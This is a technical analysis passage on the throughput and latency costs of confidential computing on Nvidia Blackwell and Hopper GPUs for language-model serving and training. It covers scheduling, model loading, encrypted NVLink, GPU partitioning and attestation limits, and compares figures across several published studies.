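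The GPUs, models and software versions also differed, so the gap cannot be divided exactly among its causes. *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026), a university study on AMD and Intel machines, also found that the result depends on the serving program, with losses of 1–13% for vLLM and 3–66% for SGLang. These percentages should not be used as Blackwell figures. However, SGLang did worse than vLLM in that study and better in Verma and Drean's tests, so the program's name is little help in predicting the overhead without its version and patches.

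### Capturing work in CUDA graphs

The company should first make sure its serving program captures as much of each step as possible in CUDA graphs. Many programs do this by default, but code that inspects or changes the model's internal values during a run may force eager mode. In Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test, eager mode produced 127 tokens per second in confidential mode, against 1,179 with graphs.

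Graphs can also shorten the time to first token. On Nemotron with 16 requests, capturing prefill as well as decode cut the average from 1,114 to 380 ms in confidential mode. The gain was almost the same with the mode off, so the company would want this setting on any server.

Some programs compile several kernels into one and choose the fastest version by timing each candidate. In confidential mode, the timer is unreliable, so the program can choose a slow version. Park and Thans found that this kind of compilation speeds up SGLang on an ordinary machine but slows it down in confidential mode, possibly because of the timer. Nvidia fixed the problem in FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines for language models, by replacing the event timer with the GPU's global clock.

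### Moving the token readback

A serving program can move the blocking copy to a separate worker thread. The copy still takes as long, but the scheduler can prepare the next step while it runs. Nvidia added this to SGLang and TensorRT-LLM.

Yin and Wang wrote a patch of about 30 lines that does the same for vLLM. With 512 requests, it raised confidential throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 with confidential mode off. The patch therefore recovered 492 of the 994 tokens per second lost, or about half, and brought the server to 92% of normal throughput. Phala misstates the 92% figure in its summary of the paper, writing that the patch "recovers up to 92% of lost performance".

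With 128 requests, it recovered only 31% of the loss. Yin and Wang did not repeat the B300 test, but they later ported the idea to a Hopper GPU and gained 6–7%.

### Turning off asynchronous scheduling

If the company cannot patch vLLM, it can start vLLM with `--no-async-scheduling`, which makes the CPU finish reading back one step before it prepares the next. Yin and Wang tested this on Qwen3.6-27B with 128 requests.

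| Scheduling | Mode off | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous, the default | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Synchronous | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

The option recovers 57% of the loss, leaving a 9% loss compared with the best normal result. Yin and Wang stress that the two synchronous results differ by only about 1%, but a company with an ordinary server would not choose the slower synchronous setting.

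The same distinction matters more for mixture-of-experts models. On Qwen3.6-35B, synchronous scheduling raised confidential throughput from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second, which Yin and Wang say recovered about 80% of the penalty. Measured against the default throughput of 5,282 tokens per second with confidential computing off, it recovered 24% of the penalty and left throughput 19% lower.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. The option raised confidential throughput by 16% in the test above but by 6% in a later series with the same number of requests, so the company should test both settings on its own workload. If it can use a patched program, the worker thread is the better choice for a busy server because it keeps the benefit of overlapping.

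### Keeping data on the GPU

Weights that stay in GPU memory cross the slow link only once. The KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model does not have to reprocess the conversation for each new token, should also stay there if it fits. Some servers move unused parts of the cache to CPU memory and bring them back when a user returns.

Yin and Wang tested a workload that restored 1.1 GiB of cache for each request. Time to first token rose from 405 ms with confidential mode off to 935 ms with it on. At 11.26 GB/s, copying 1.1 GiB takes about 105 ms, so the slower link explains only a small part of the increase. Most of the increase came from copies queuing behind the scheduler's traffic, and synchronous scheduling reduced time to first token to 413 ms.

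If the cache does not fit, the company can be more selective about what it moves. On the RTX PRO 6000, Yin and Wang set vLLM to save only blocks that it had seen at least twice. The data copied out fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB, and time to first token fell from 1,615 to 544 ms. Recomputing the cache may even be faster, since Park and Thans found that swapping could increase total response time by up to 50% compared with recomputing.

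The company should also retest speculative decoding against ordinary decoding in confidential mode. In speculative decoding, the server guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, which normally saves time but adds exchanges with the CPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead of confidential mode on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. Speculative decoding could still be faster than ordinary decoding despite this overhead, because it starts from a faster baseline.

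For large copies, pinned memory may no longer be faster than ordinary memory. On a B300 in confidential mode, Verma and Drean measured 4–11 GB/s from pinned memory and 15 GB/s from ordinary memory.

Updating OpenSSL to speed up encryption may help less than Nvidia's advice implies. Yin and Wang lost only 3.4% of transfer speed when they switched off the CPU's newer wide-vector encryption instructions, but speed fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s when they switched off the basic encryption instructions instead. The company should make sure the CVM can use the basic instructions, and then expect more from changing the serving program than from updating the library.

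### Loading a 59 GiB model

GPT-OSS-120B takes up 59 GiB, or about 63.4 GB. At the B300's confidential speed of 11.26 GB/s in one context, copying it to the GPU should take:

63.4 GB ÷ 11.26 GB/s = 5.6 s

At the normal speed of 55.48 GB/s, the transfer would take 1.1 s, but vLLM's default loader took 287 s in confidential mode. The link accounts for only about 2% of that time, so even TEE-I/O would hardly speed up the loader. Yin and Wang attribute the slow loading to how the loader reads the files, stages the data and sends it through a single context.

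They then improved the loader in several steps. Each step gave similar results on both Blackwell systems.

| Loader | B300 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 287.09 s | 287.41 s |
| Default with eight threads | 56.82 s | 66.79 s |
| fastsafetensors, a faster file loader | 36.34 s | 36.83 s |
| With a pool of eight CUDA contexts | 19.99 s | 20.46 s |
| With the pool prepared in advance | 8.36 s | 8.80 s |

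The pool works because separate contexts can copy in parallel, but contexts are slow to create in confidential mode. Yin and Wang measured 5.2 s to create the contexts for eight workers and 3.9 s to remove them. A loader that made a new context for each of the model's 15 files took 254 s, hardly better than the default. The fastest version creates the contexts before loading starts and removes them after it ends, so its 8.4 s load time excludes both steps. Yin and Wang label this result "warm", which probably means the model files were already in the CVM's memory. A server starting from a cold disk would take longer.

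Yin and Wang attribute the 34-fold difference between 287 s and 8.4 s to confidential computing. However, they measured every loader with confidential mode on and did not time the default loader with it off, so the figure shows how much a better loader helps, not how much confidential mode slows loading.

The estimate for the B200 is less certain because Asad and Grunseid report a CPU-to-GPU speed of about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, without explaining the difference. Copying the same model would take about 6 s at the higher speed and 18 s at the lower one. The company can settle this by timing one large copy on the server it plans to rent.

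Loading time matters whenever a CVM restarts, which happens after a crash or update, or when the company wants new session keys. With the default loader, each restart takes the model offline for almost five minutes, plus the time for attestation.

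## Running several GPUs over encrypted NVLink

A model too large for one GPU must be split across several, which then exchange partial results many times for every token. Blackwell encrypts this traffic over NVLink, which adds overhead that single-GPU tests do not measure. A multi-GPU setup also depends on the switches between the GPUs, which are controlled by software on the untrusted host.

Traffic between GPUs depends on how the company splits the model. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and all of them work on the same token. The GPUs then add their partial results together so that each has the total, an operation called an all-reduce. Verma and Drean describe one after each of the two main blocks in a layer, so a 60-layer model needs 120 per step. In expert parallelism, which suits mixture-of-experts models, each GPU holds different experts. The GPUs send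 each token's data to whichever one holds the expert it needs, an exchange called an all-to-all. In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs handles its own requests, so little data passes between them.

### What the NVLink hardware encrypts

According to the reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption*, Blackwell's NVLink has its own cryptography hardware that runs at close to link speed. The sending GPU encrypts the data and the receiving GPU decrypts it, without using the CPU or a bounce buffer.

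Data travels between the GPUs through NVSwitch, the chip that connects all the GPUs on the board. Verma and Drean explain that NVSwitch is outside Blackwell's trusted boundary, so it forwards ciphertext that it cannot decrypt.

Two GPUs can exchange encrypted data only if they share a key that the host and the switches lack. The forum reply does not explain how they get one. The rest of the design suggests that the Nvidia driver inside the CVM, which already has an SPDM session with each GPU, could deliver the keys or relay a key exchange between the GPUs without revealing the keys to the host. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia calls the scheme Multi-Party Trust NVLink encryption, but they measured its speed and did not examine its security.

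In tests by Yin and Wang, the driver inside the CVM reported whether it was in the encrypted multi-GPU mode. A tenant can rely on that report only if attestation has already confirmed which driver is running.

### Dividing eight GPUs into partitions

Fabric Manager, the host software that programs the NVLink switches, decides which GPUs can reach each other. On an eight-GPU B300 server, Yin and Wang found 15 partition definitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four GPUs each, four with two GPUs each, and eight with a single GPU. The host activates a partition before it starts the tenant's CVM, which takes 10 to 20 seconds, and then assigns the partition's GPUs to the CVM.

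Partition sizes are fixed, so a company that needs three GPUs has to take four, and one that needs five has to take all eight. The board has only two four-GPU partitions, so a small tenant in each half leaves no room for a four-GPU tenant, even if six GPUs are idle.

Yin and Wang ran two tenants at once on separate two-GPU partitions. Each tenant could see only its own two GPUs and could not see the host's management network cards. Inside one tenant's CVM, data moved between the GPUs at 510 GB/s, about 45 times as fast as a confidential copy from the CPU in a single CUDA context. They also started two four-GPU tenants side by side, and the GPUs in both passed attestation, but a software fault stopped them from running CUDA programs on four GPUs. A Fabric Manager bug blocked their eight-GPU test. Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight B200s, and Verma and Drean on eight B300s, so eight-GPU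 partitions do work.

The bug came from out-of-date partition records on the host, which caused memory-mapping errors inside the guest. Yin and Wang recommend checking Fabric Manager's state before every start. A failed NVLink set-up can also show up as extremely slow data transfer. With NVLink disabled, Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, fell back to an ordinary network connection and moved data at about 10 MB/s. However, a tenant using only one B300 may have to disable NVLink, because CUDA otherwise fails to start while it waits for the switches.

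### What the tenant cannot check

From inside the CVM, the company can check the CPU's evidence, the attestation report of each GPU, and the health and layout of the NVLink connections. Yin and Wang found that the company could not check Fabric Manager, its configuration, or the routing tables that determine where NVLink traffic goes. The host controls all three, and no signed evidence covers them. A tenant with a single GPU on PCIe does not have this problem.

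Yin and Wang do not demonstrate an attack, and encryption limits what a hostile host could gain. If the host rerouted traffic to a GPU outside the partition, that GPU would receive ciphertext but would not have the key to decrypt it. The host could still cut the links, which confidential computing does not prevent, and it could probably measure how much data the GPUs exchange.

The danger would be greater if the host could influence which GPUs receive keys, because the wrong GPU could then decrypt the data. The seriousness of the gap therefore depends on how the keys are set up. A company with very valuable weights should ask Nvidia how the GPUs authenticate each other and whether Fabric Manager is involved. The company's record of GPU identities also matters, because a healthy NVLink connection does not prove that the GPU at the other end is the expected one.

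Yin and Wang (May 2026) suggest running Fabric Manager in a protected virtual machine that the tenant can attest, or signing the routing tables. A provider that claims to have closed the gap since then should be able to produce evidence that a remote verifier can check, not just a health report from the host.

### The raw cost of encryption

Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink on four B200s with confidential mode off and on.

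| Operation | Mode off | Confidential mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | 12.0% |
| Write by copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | 10.9% |
| Write in both directions by copy engines | 18,471 GB/s | 16,411 GB/s | 11.2% |
| Read by the GPU's compute units | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | 18.1% |
| Write by the GPU's compute units | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | 18.3% |
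| All-reduce through NCCL | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 15.7% |
| All-to-all through NCCL | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 12.8% |
| Small write from one GPU to another | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The copy figures are probably totals over the twelve ordered pairs among the four GPUs, which would be about 764 GB/s per pair with the mode off.

Asad and Grunseid report a 10% bandwidth loss for both NCCL operations, but the speeds in the same rows give losses of 15.7% and 12.8%. They explain the 10% by saying that overlapping transfers hide some of the overhead. That explanation is unnecessary with the recomputed figures, because both operations lose more bandwidth than plain copies by the copy engines.

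Verma and Drean measured similar results on eight B300s. Large transfers kept 89% of their normal bandwidth, and each exchange of up to 1 MB took an extra 10 to 15 µs. Encryption itself may not cause this delay, because they measured a similar one on Hopper, where NVLink traffic is unencrypted. They suspect the cause is a fixed amount of work that the GPU's firmware does whenever it starts a transfer in confidential mode.

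Instructions from the CPU also take longer when a CVM has several GPUs. Verma and Drean found that the overhead of launching a kernel doubled from one Blackwell GPU to two. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 µs per submission in an eight-GPU partition, compared with 15.7 µs on a single GPU. They conclude that the time per submission grows with partition size, whereas Verma and Drean saw a single jump when multi-GPU mode was turned on. Neither study explains the increase.

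### From link speed to step time

A slower link lengthens a step only while the GPUs are waiting for data and have nothing else to compute. That waiting time is the exposed communication. If it makes up a quarter of each step and bandwidth falls by 11%, the step becomes longer by:

0.25 × (1 ÷ 0.89 − 1) = 0.031, or about 3%

With the 15.7% loss on all-reduce operations, the same step would take 4.6% longer. Asad and Grunseid point out that even a program that did nothing but communicate would lose at most the same percentage of throughput as the link loses in bandwidth.

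The ceiling can be used to check whether encryption can explain a measured loss. The largest throughput loss that Asad and Grunseid measured on eight GPUs with their recommended serving set-up was 14.4%, which means that the work takes 16.8% longer. Slower all-reduce operations could account for all of that only if the GPUs spent about 90% of their time waiting for them, so something else probably contributes to the loss.

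The effect of the added latency is harder to estimate. If each of the 120 all-reduce operations in a 60-layer model took 11 µs longer, a step would take an extra 1.3 ms. But in Asad and Grunseid's test with a single request, MiniMax-M2.7 produced a token about every 5.8 ms with the mode off and was no slower with it on, so a serving program can evidently avoid or hide most of that delay.

### Serving MiniMax-M2.7 on B200s

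MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters. Asad and Grunseid served it with a patched version of SGLang, using tensor parallelism across all eight B200s.

| Prompt and answer length, in tokens | Requests at once | Mode off, tokens/s | Confidential mode, tokens/s | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 and 256 | 32 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% |
| 1,024 and 512 | 32 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% |
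| 1,024 and 1,024 | 32 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% |
| 1,024 and 2,048 | 32 | 2,582 | 2,510 | 2.8% |
| 1,024 and 2,048 | 1 | 173 | 177 | None |
| 1,024 and 2,048 | 128 | 6,042 | 5,717 | 5.4% |
| 32,768 and 2,048 | 16 | 1,155 | 1,159 | None |

The fourth row uses the median of five runs in each mode, and a second set of five gave a loss of 3.6%. Asad and Grunseid therefore put the loss at about 3%. The other rows are single runs, which are less reliable. Single runs of the fourth-row workload gave losses of 1.1% and 4.8%.

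Answer length has the largest effect. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to prefill, when the GPUs exchange results for all the prompt's tokens at once. During decode, they exchange results for only one token per request at a time, and they can send that data while doing other work. A longer answer spreads the prefill overhead over more tokens.

The throughput figures suggest that confidential mode adds a fixed amount of server time per request. Dividing answer length by throughput gives the server time each request uses. Confidential mode added about 25 ms for answers of 256 and 512 tokens, 30 ms for 1,024 and 23 to 30 ms for 2,048.

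In another set of tests, confidential mode added 19 ms per request for 512-token prompts and 17 ms for 4,096-token prompts. These results give less support to the idea that the overhead comes from encrypting prefill traffic, which grows with prompt length. A fixed overhead for admitting each request, such as extra copies or kernel submissions, would fit better, although nobody has tested that directly. If this explanation is right, better serving software could remove some of the loss that Asad and Grunseid describe as a hardware floor.

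If customers ask for short classifications or one-paragraph answers, the company should plan for a loss of 10 to 15%, even with well-tuned software. For long documents or code, 3 to 5% is a better estimate.

### Results on B300s

Nvidia tested a larger mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.5-397B, on a B300 server with a patched SGLang, and reports that confidential computing reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance. Answers were 1,024 tokens long in every test.

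| Requests at once | Throughput lost, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput lost, 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average loss across the fourteen tests is 3.9%, so 96% is a fairer summary than 98%. The results agree well with Asad and Grunseid's for answers of similar length. Nvidia ran the baseline without `--enable-symm-mem`, an SGLang option intended to speed up collective operations. If that option speeds up an ordinary server, the loss compared with the best ordinary set-up is larger than the table shows.

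Unmodified software performs far worse. Verma and Drean served Kimi K2.6, another large mixture-of-experts model, on eight B300s using vLLM without changes for confidential mode. With one request, the time between tokens more than doubled and the server kept 52% of its decode throughput. With 32 requests and long prompts, it kept 70%.

The loss on Kimi fell as the server became busier, which is the pattern a fixed delay per step produces, because the delay is a smaller share of a longer step. The loss on MiniMax rose from nothing to about 5%, which is the pattern growing traffic between GPUs produces. Most of the loss on Kimi therefore probably comes from the exchanges between CPU and GPU that also slow vLLM on a single GPU, made worse by the slower submissions in a multi-GPU partition. The company should fix its serving program before attributing the loss to NVLink.

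### The loss of multicast

On an ordinary server, a GPU can use multicast to send data once and have NVSwitch deliver it to several other GPUs. NVSwitch can also do the additions in an all-reduce, so each GPU sends its partial result once and receives the total. Both features save bandwidth, and in-switch addition also frees the GPUs' compute units for other work.

In confidential mode on Blackwell, NVSwitch handles only ciphertext, so it cannot add up the numbers passing through it. Verma and Drean explain that Nvidia therefore disables multicast, and the GPUs pass partial results to each other and do the additions themselves. This may be why all-reduce lost more bandwidth than all-to-all in the four-GPU test, since all-to-all gains little from multicast.

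The indirect effect can be larger, because some fast GPU kernels need multicast memory even if they hardly use it. These kernels combine an all-reduce with the calculation that follows it. Without multicast memory, the serving program falls back to separate, slower operations. Nvidia patched SGLang and FlashInfer so that one such kernel uses ordinary shared GPU memory instead. Asad and Grunseid used the same kind of fix in their MiniMax tests.

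gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported* gives a much larger figure for the same model that Nvidia tested, Qwen3.5-397B on SGLang. The article is AI-generated. It credits the figure to a GitHub ticket from the cloud company Verda, which the research firm SemiAnalysis then publicised, and it gives no test conditions. It does not even specify the measure. If 61% is the fall in throughput, the server kept 39% of its speed. If each step took 61% longer, the server kept 62%.

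The number is plausible for software without the patch, but it is poor evidence about a patched server. Nvidia's B300 test, which included the patches for SGLang and FlashInfer, measured a loss of at most 7.5% on that model. gentic.news also claims that no software change can help because the limit is in the hardware. The hardware does limit multicast, but the patch shows that a kernel can often do without it. A company that sees a loss of this size should first check whether its version of SGLang includes the patch.

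### Training

During training, the GPUs run large calculations and exchange results throughout each step. Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models on eight B200s, a dense one with 41 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts one with about 43 billion. Verma and Drean fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on eight B300s.

| Training job | GPUs | Extra time per step | Throughput lost |
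|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 41B, bf16, tensor parallelism | Eight B200s | 13% | 12% |
| Dense 41B, FP8, tensor parallelism | Eight B200s | 24% | 19% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43B, expert parallelism | Eight B200s | 11% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | Eight B300s | 27% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | Eight B300s | 42% | 29.7% |

Asad and Grunseid report a 10 to 13% performance loss in training, which leaves out their FP8 result. They attribute the whole loss to encrypted traffic between GPUs, and argue that FP8 loses more because its calculations are shorter, so communication takes up a larger share of the step. Their timings do not fit that explanation. With confidential mode off, the FP8 step took 14.5 seconds and the bf16 step took 13.95. Confidential mode then added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step and 1.85 seconds to the bf16 step. The FP8 loss is also larger than any bandwidth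 loss in the NVLink test, so something else must slow the step. Their advice to use bf16 still holds for this model, since it was faster in both modes.

Verma and Drean's performance losses are about twice as large as those for bf16. They attribute the losses to overhead in every step from launching work, moving data and coordinating the GPUs. LoRA updates only a small set of added weights, so each step has less calculation and the overhead takes up a larger share of the time. Their runs used a different training program, model and GPU, with one run per mode, so it is impossible to tell how much each of these contributes to the difference.

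A company planning a confidential training run on one server should allow for a performance loss of 10 to 30% and time a few dozen steps of its own job before it commits. This estimate does not cover a run across several servers, which would also lose GPUDirect RDMA.

### How to split a model

If the model fits on one GPU, the company should keep it there to avoid encrypted NVLink traffic, the slower submissions of multi-GPU mode, and dependence on Fabric Manager's routing. Storing the weights in a smaller number format can make the model fit. Asad and Grunseid served a compressed 72-billion-parameter model on a single B200 with a loss of under 1%.

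A model that does not fit on one GPU should run on the smallest partition that holds its weights and KV cache, with more copies of the model if more throughput is needed. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main MiniMax test, which used eight GPUs, with tensor parallelism across four B200s. The loss from confidential mode fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and confidential throughput was 2,420 tokens per second, about 96% of the eight-GPU figure.

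Two such copies would serve 64 requests at an estimated 4,840 tokens per second, about 23% faster than the 3,943 measured for a single eight-GPU copy. With confidential mode off, the gain is 18%, so most of the advantage comes from the model and would exist on any server. The estimate assumes that the two copies do not slow each other down, which nobody tested. The second copy of the weights takes up roughly 115 GB at four bits per parameter, less than a tenth of the server's GPU memory.

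Verma and Drean's results on Kimi K2.6 support the same conclusion. These figures are the share of its normal throughput that each split kept in confidential mode.

| Requests at once | Split across four GPUs | Split across eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 46% |
| 4 | 64% | 43% |
| 128 | 73% | 68% |

Each percentage is relative to the same split with confidential mode off, so the table does not show which split is faster. An eight-way split could still answer a single user faster. A company that cares most about response time has to compare the actual times.

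For mixture-of-experts models, Asad and Grunseid advise splitting the experts across GPUs and letting each GPU handle the attention layers for its own requests, which removes all-reduce operations from those layers. They base the advice on two sets of runs with 32 requests and 256-token answers.

| Prompt length, in tokens | MiniMax-M2.7, attention split across two GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B, attention not split |
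|---|---|---|
| 4k | 9.0% lost | 11.1% lost |
| 8k | 12.6% lost | 8.3% lost |
| 16k | 11.4% lost | 2.2% lost |
| 32k | 14.5% lost | 1.9% lost |

The trends are clear, but the columns differ in model, number format and GPU count as well as in the split. The eight-way split of MiniMax also lost no performance on 32,768-token prompts when answers were 2,048 tokens long, so tensor parallelism does not always reduce performance on long prompts. The advice is worth testing on a server that handles long prompts and short answers, where the possible gain is largest.

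The company also has to decide whether two four-GPU copies of the model should share one CVM. A single CVM for all eight GPUs needs one attestation and one release of the key to the weights. Two CVMs need two of each, but a customer who exploits a flaw in one serving program would reach only half of the company's traffic. With two CVMs, the provider could also rent half of the board to another tenant, and the company would rely on the partitions to keep that tenant out.

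## Comparing the overhead with Hopper's confidential mode

The H100 and H200, Hopper's data-centre GPUs, support confidential computing either with one GPU in a CVM or with Protected PCIe, which puts all eight GPUs on a board into one CVM. The company therefore could not have rented half a board on Hopper. Most published tests show a smaller overhead on Hopper than on Blackwell, which is surprising because Hopper is older. The gap is real, but differences in how people ran the tests make it look larger.

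### Protected PCIe

Protected PCIe keeps the encrypted bounce buffers between the CPU and each GPU, but the GPUs exchange data over NVLink in plaintext. The CVM also gets the board's four NVSwitch chips, so no other tenant shares the links. Because the tenant has to trust these switches with plaintext, NVIDIA extended attestation to measure their configuration as well as the GPUs'. The mode requires driver branch 570 or later and firmware 1.7.0 or later.

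One advantage of holding the whole board on Hopper is that the tenant's evidence includes the switches. With Blackwell's partitions, the host's Fabric Manager controls the NVLink routing, and no signed evidence covers it. But on Hopper, a company whose model needs two GPUs has to rent eight.

### Why Nvidia dropped NVLink encryption

NVIDIA says it removed the encryption "to improve performance". Blackwell has cryptography hardware in NVLink, but Hopper apparently does not, so another part of the Hopper GPU would have to encrypt the traffic.

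Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, estimated what that might cost. In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own data. The GPUs then combine their gradients, the changes each one proposes to the weights, in all-reduce operations that pass data around a ring. With *n* GPUs, each all-reduce takes 2(*n* − 1) steps. In every step, a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, needed 142 all-reduces per training step, so on four GPUs each GPU had to perform:

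4 × (4 − 1) × 142 = 1,704 encryptions and decryptions

Nvidia had not released drivers for confidential training across several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote the encryption as CUDA programs and ran them alongside the training. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. On eight GPUs, a step took 16 times as long on average.

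Much of this slowdown came from many small transfers. PyTorch, the training framework, normally sends gradients as soon as they are ready, so that communication overlaps with calculation. When Lee and colleagues made it collect gradients into batches of about 400 MB, the number of transfers for GPT-2 XL fell from 145 to 9. They report that this cut the slowdown on four GPUs to 3.03 times. Their figures do not quite agree, because they also report that batching made training 7.31 times faster, which would leave a slowdown of 5.7 times.

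These results come from an emulation, not an Nvidia product. Lee and colleagues checked it against a real H100 in confidential mode, and the training times for the language models differed by 1.3% on average. But that test used one GPU, so it did not check the encryption between GPUs that causes the slowdown. GPT-2 XL also trained on one example at a time, which left little computation to mask the communication time. The study is better evidence for why Nvidia avoided software encryption on NVLink than for how much confidential mode slows Hopper.

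Someone with a probe on the unencrypted NVLink connections can read partial results computed from customers' prompts and, during training, gradients. The links also lack the authentication tags that would reveal if someone had changed the data. Lee and colleagues therefore treat NVLink as untrusted and trust only the inside of the CPU and GPU packages. Protected PCIe still guards against the host's software, so only someone with physical access can exploit the weakness.

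### Measurements on one Hopper GPU

The best-known Hopper figure comes from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), in which Zhu, Yin and colleagues served three models on an H100 and an H200, using vLLM 0.5.4 and a set of real chat conversations. They measured speed with one request at a time and with as many as the server could handle. The table gives the throughput lost in confidential mode.

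| GPU | Model | One request at a time | Full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.85% | 3.22% |
| H100 | Phi-3-14B | 4.58% | 2.31% |
| H100 | Llama-3.1-70B, four-bit | None | None |
| H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.84% | 7.55% |
| H200 | Phi-3-14B | 6.24% | 7.41% |
| H200 | Llama-3.1-70B, four-bit | 2.29% | 0.63% |

Zhu and colleagues summarise this as an overhead below 7% for most typical queries, and nearly zero for larger models and longer sequences. The 7% figure fits the H100 better than the H200. The near-zero result for the largest model, at 70B, depends on how slowly it ran. On the H100 it produced about 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 ms. Confidential mode added about 0.6 ms per token to Llama-3.1-8B, which would be negligible in a 400 ms step. A server that ran the 70B model faster would probably show a higher overhead.

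The claim that the performance loss shrinks with longer sequences is also weak. On the H100, the loss for the 8B model fell only from 7.16% for short sequences to 6.65% for long ones. On the H200, the loss for Phi-3 rose from 5.74% to 6.35%. Several of the researchers worked at Phala, including Hang Yin, who later co-wrote the company's Blackwell study.

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar figures in *Confidential LLM Inference*. They served Llama 2 7B with vLLM on H100s rented from Microsoft Azure and measured an overhead of 4.4% to 7.5%, which was smaller for larger batches and longer inputs. They compared a confidential Azure instance with an ordinary one, so the two runs used different machines.

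The study mainly covered running the same model entirely on Intel CPUs, where TDX added 5.5–10.7% overhead, about as much as confidential mode added on the GPU. For small batches, however, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU, and the costs evened out at a batch size of 128. Intel provided the hardware, but that doesn't change the conclusion that a system with low overhead can still be expensive to run.

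A more recent test found larger losses. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) sent requests at a fixed rate to a Google Cloud instance with one H100. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They divide the difference by the confidential throughput, so these percentages are the extra capacity a confidential server needs to match a non-confidential one. Relative to non-confidential throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

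They also found that time to first token rose by 22–28% at the fixed rate. According to their benchmark's labels, the first token took 280 seconds or more even with confidential mode off. If the labels are right, the server was overloaded and requests spent most of that time in a queue, so the increase mainly reflects lower throughput. The result does not show how much longer a single user would wait on a server with spare capacity.

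In another test, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running at once. Qwen3 reached its maximum throughput at about 32 requests in confidential mode and about 40 without it. They advise planning for 15–25% more capacity and then testing with the real workload.

Nobody has tested why these losses are two to three times those in the earlier studies. Wang and colleagues did not profile the GPU or the copies. The heavy load on their servers and changes in serving software since 2024 may both contribute. Until someone repeats the 2024 test with current software, the 7% figure is best read as a result for 2024 software.

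Confidential mode slows a GPU much more when it has to load whole models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 that switched between three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as requests arrived. Throughput was 45–70% higher with confidential mode off, which means that confidential mode reduced it by about 31–41%. With a 40-second limit on each request, the server met the limit for 70% of requests with confidential mode off and 50% with it on. With an 80-second limit, it met the limit for more than 90% of requests in both modes. Dedicating a GPU to each model could avoid most of this loss.

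### The same tests on both generations

The encrypted path is about equally fast on Hopper and Blackwell. Yin and Wang added a control run on one H200 to their Blackwell study. Confidential mode cut the H200's CPU-to-GPU copy speed from 55.32 to 10.03 GB/s, compared with 11.26 GB/s on the B300 in the same mode. Adding CUDA streams did not speed up small copies on either generation. On the H200, a 32-byte copy took 35 µs with one stream and 34 µs with sixteen.

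CPU encryption has become faster since Hopper's launch. Lee and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of 4 GB/s, less than half of what Yin and Wang later measured. The increase may come partly from a faster CPU as well as from newer software.

The generations differ more when serving a model. Yin and Wang ran Qwen3.6-27B on vLLM with asynchronous scheduling and then without it.

| GPU and scheduling | Mode off | Confidential mode |
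|---|---|---|
| H200, asynchronous | 3,497 tokens/s | 3,106 tokens/s |
| H200, synchronous | 3,174 tokens/s | 3,133 tokens/s |
| B300, asynchronous | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| B300, synchronous | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

Asynchronous scheduling normally makes the H200 10% faster. In confidential mode, it makes no difference to the H200's speed but slows the B300. The tests on the two GPUs may have used different vLLM versions.

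Verma and Drean used the same method on eight H200s (Hopper) and eight B300s (Blackwell). Launching a kernel took about 2.0 times as long with confidential mode on as with it off on Hopper, and 3.5 times as long on Blackwell. On Hopper the overhead was the same for one GPU as for several, but on Blackwell it doubled with several GPUs. They don't know why, but they expect Nvidia to be able to fix it. For a busy server, they suggest planning for a loss of about 14% on Hopper and 25–30% on Blackwell.

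### Why a faster GPU can lose a larger share

Suppose a decode step normally takes 30 ms and confidential mode adds 3 ms. The server loses 3 ÷ 33, or 9%, of its throughput. If a faster GPU cuts the normal step to 20 ms but confidential mode still adds 3 ms, the loss rises to 3 ÷ 23, or 13%, because the same delay is a larger share of a shorter step.

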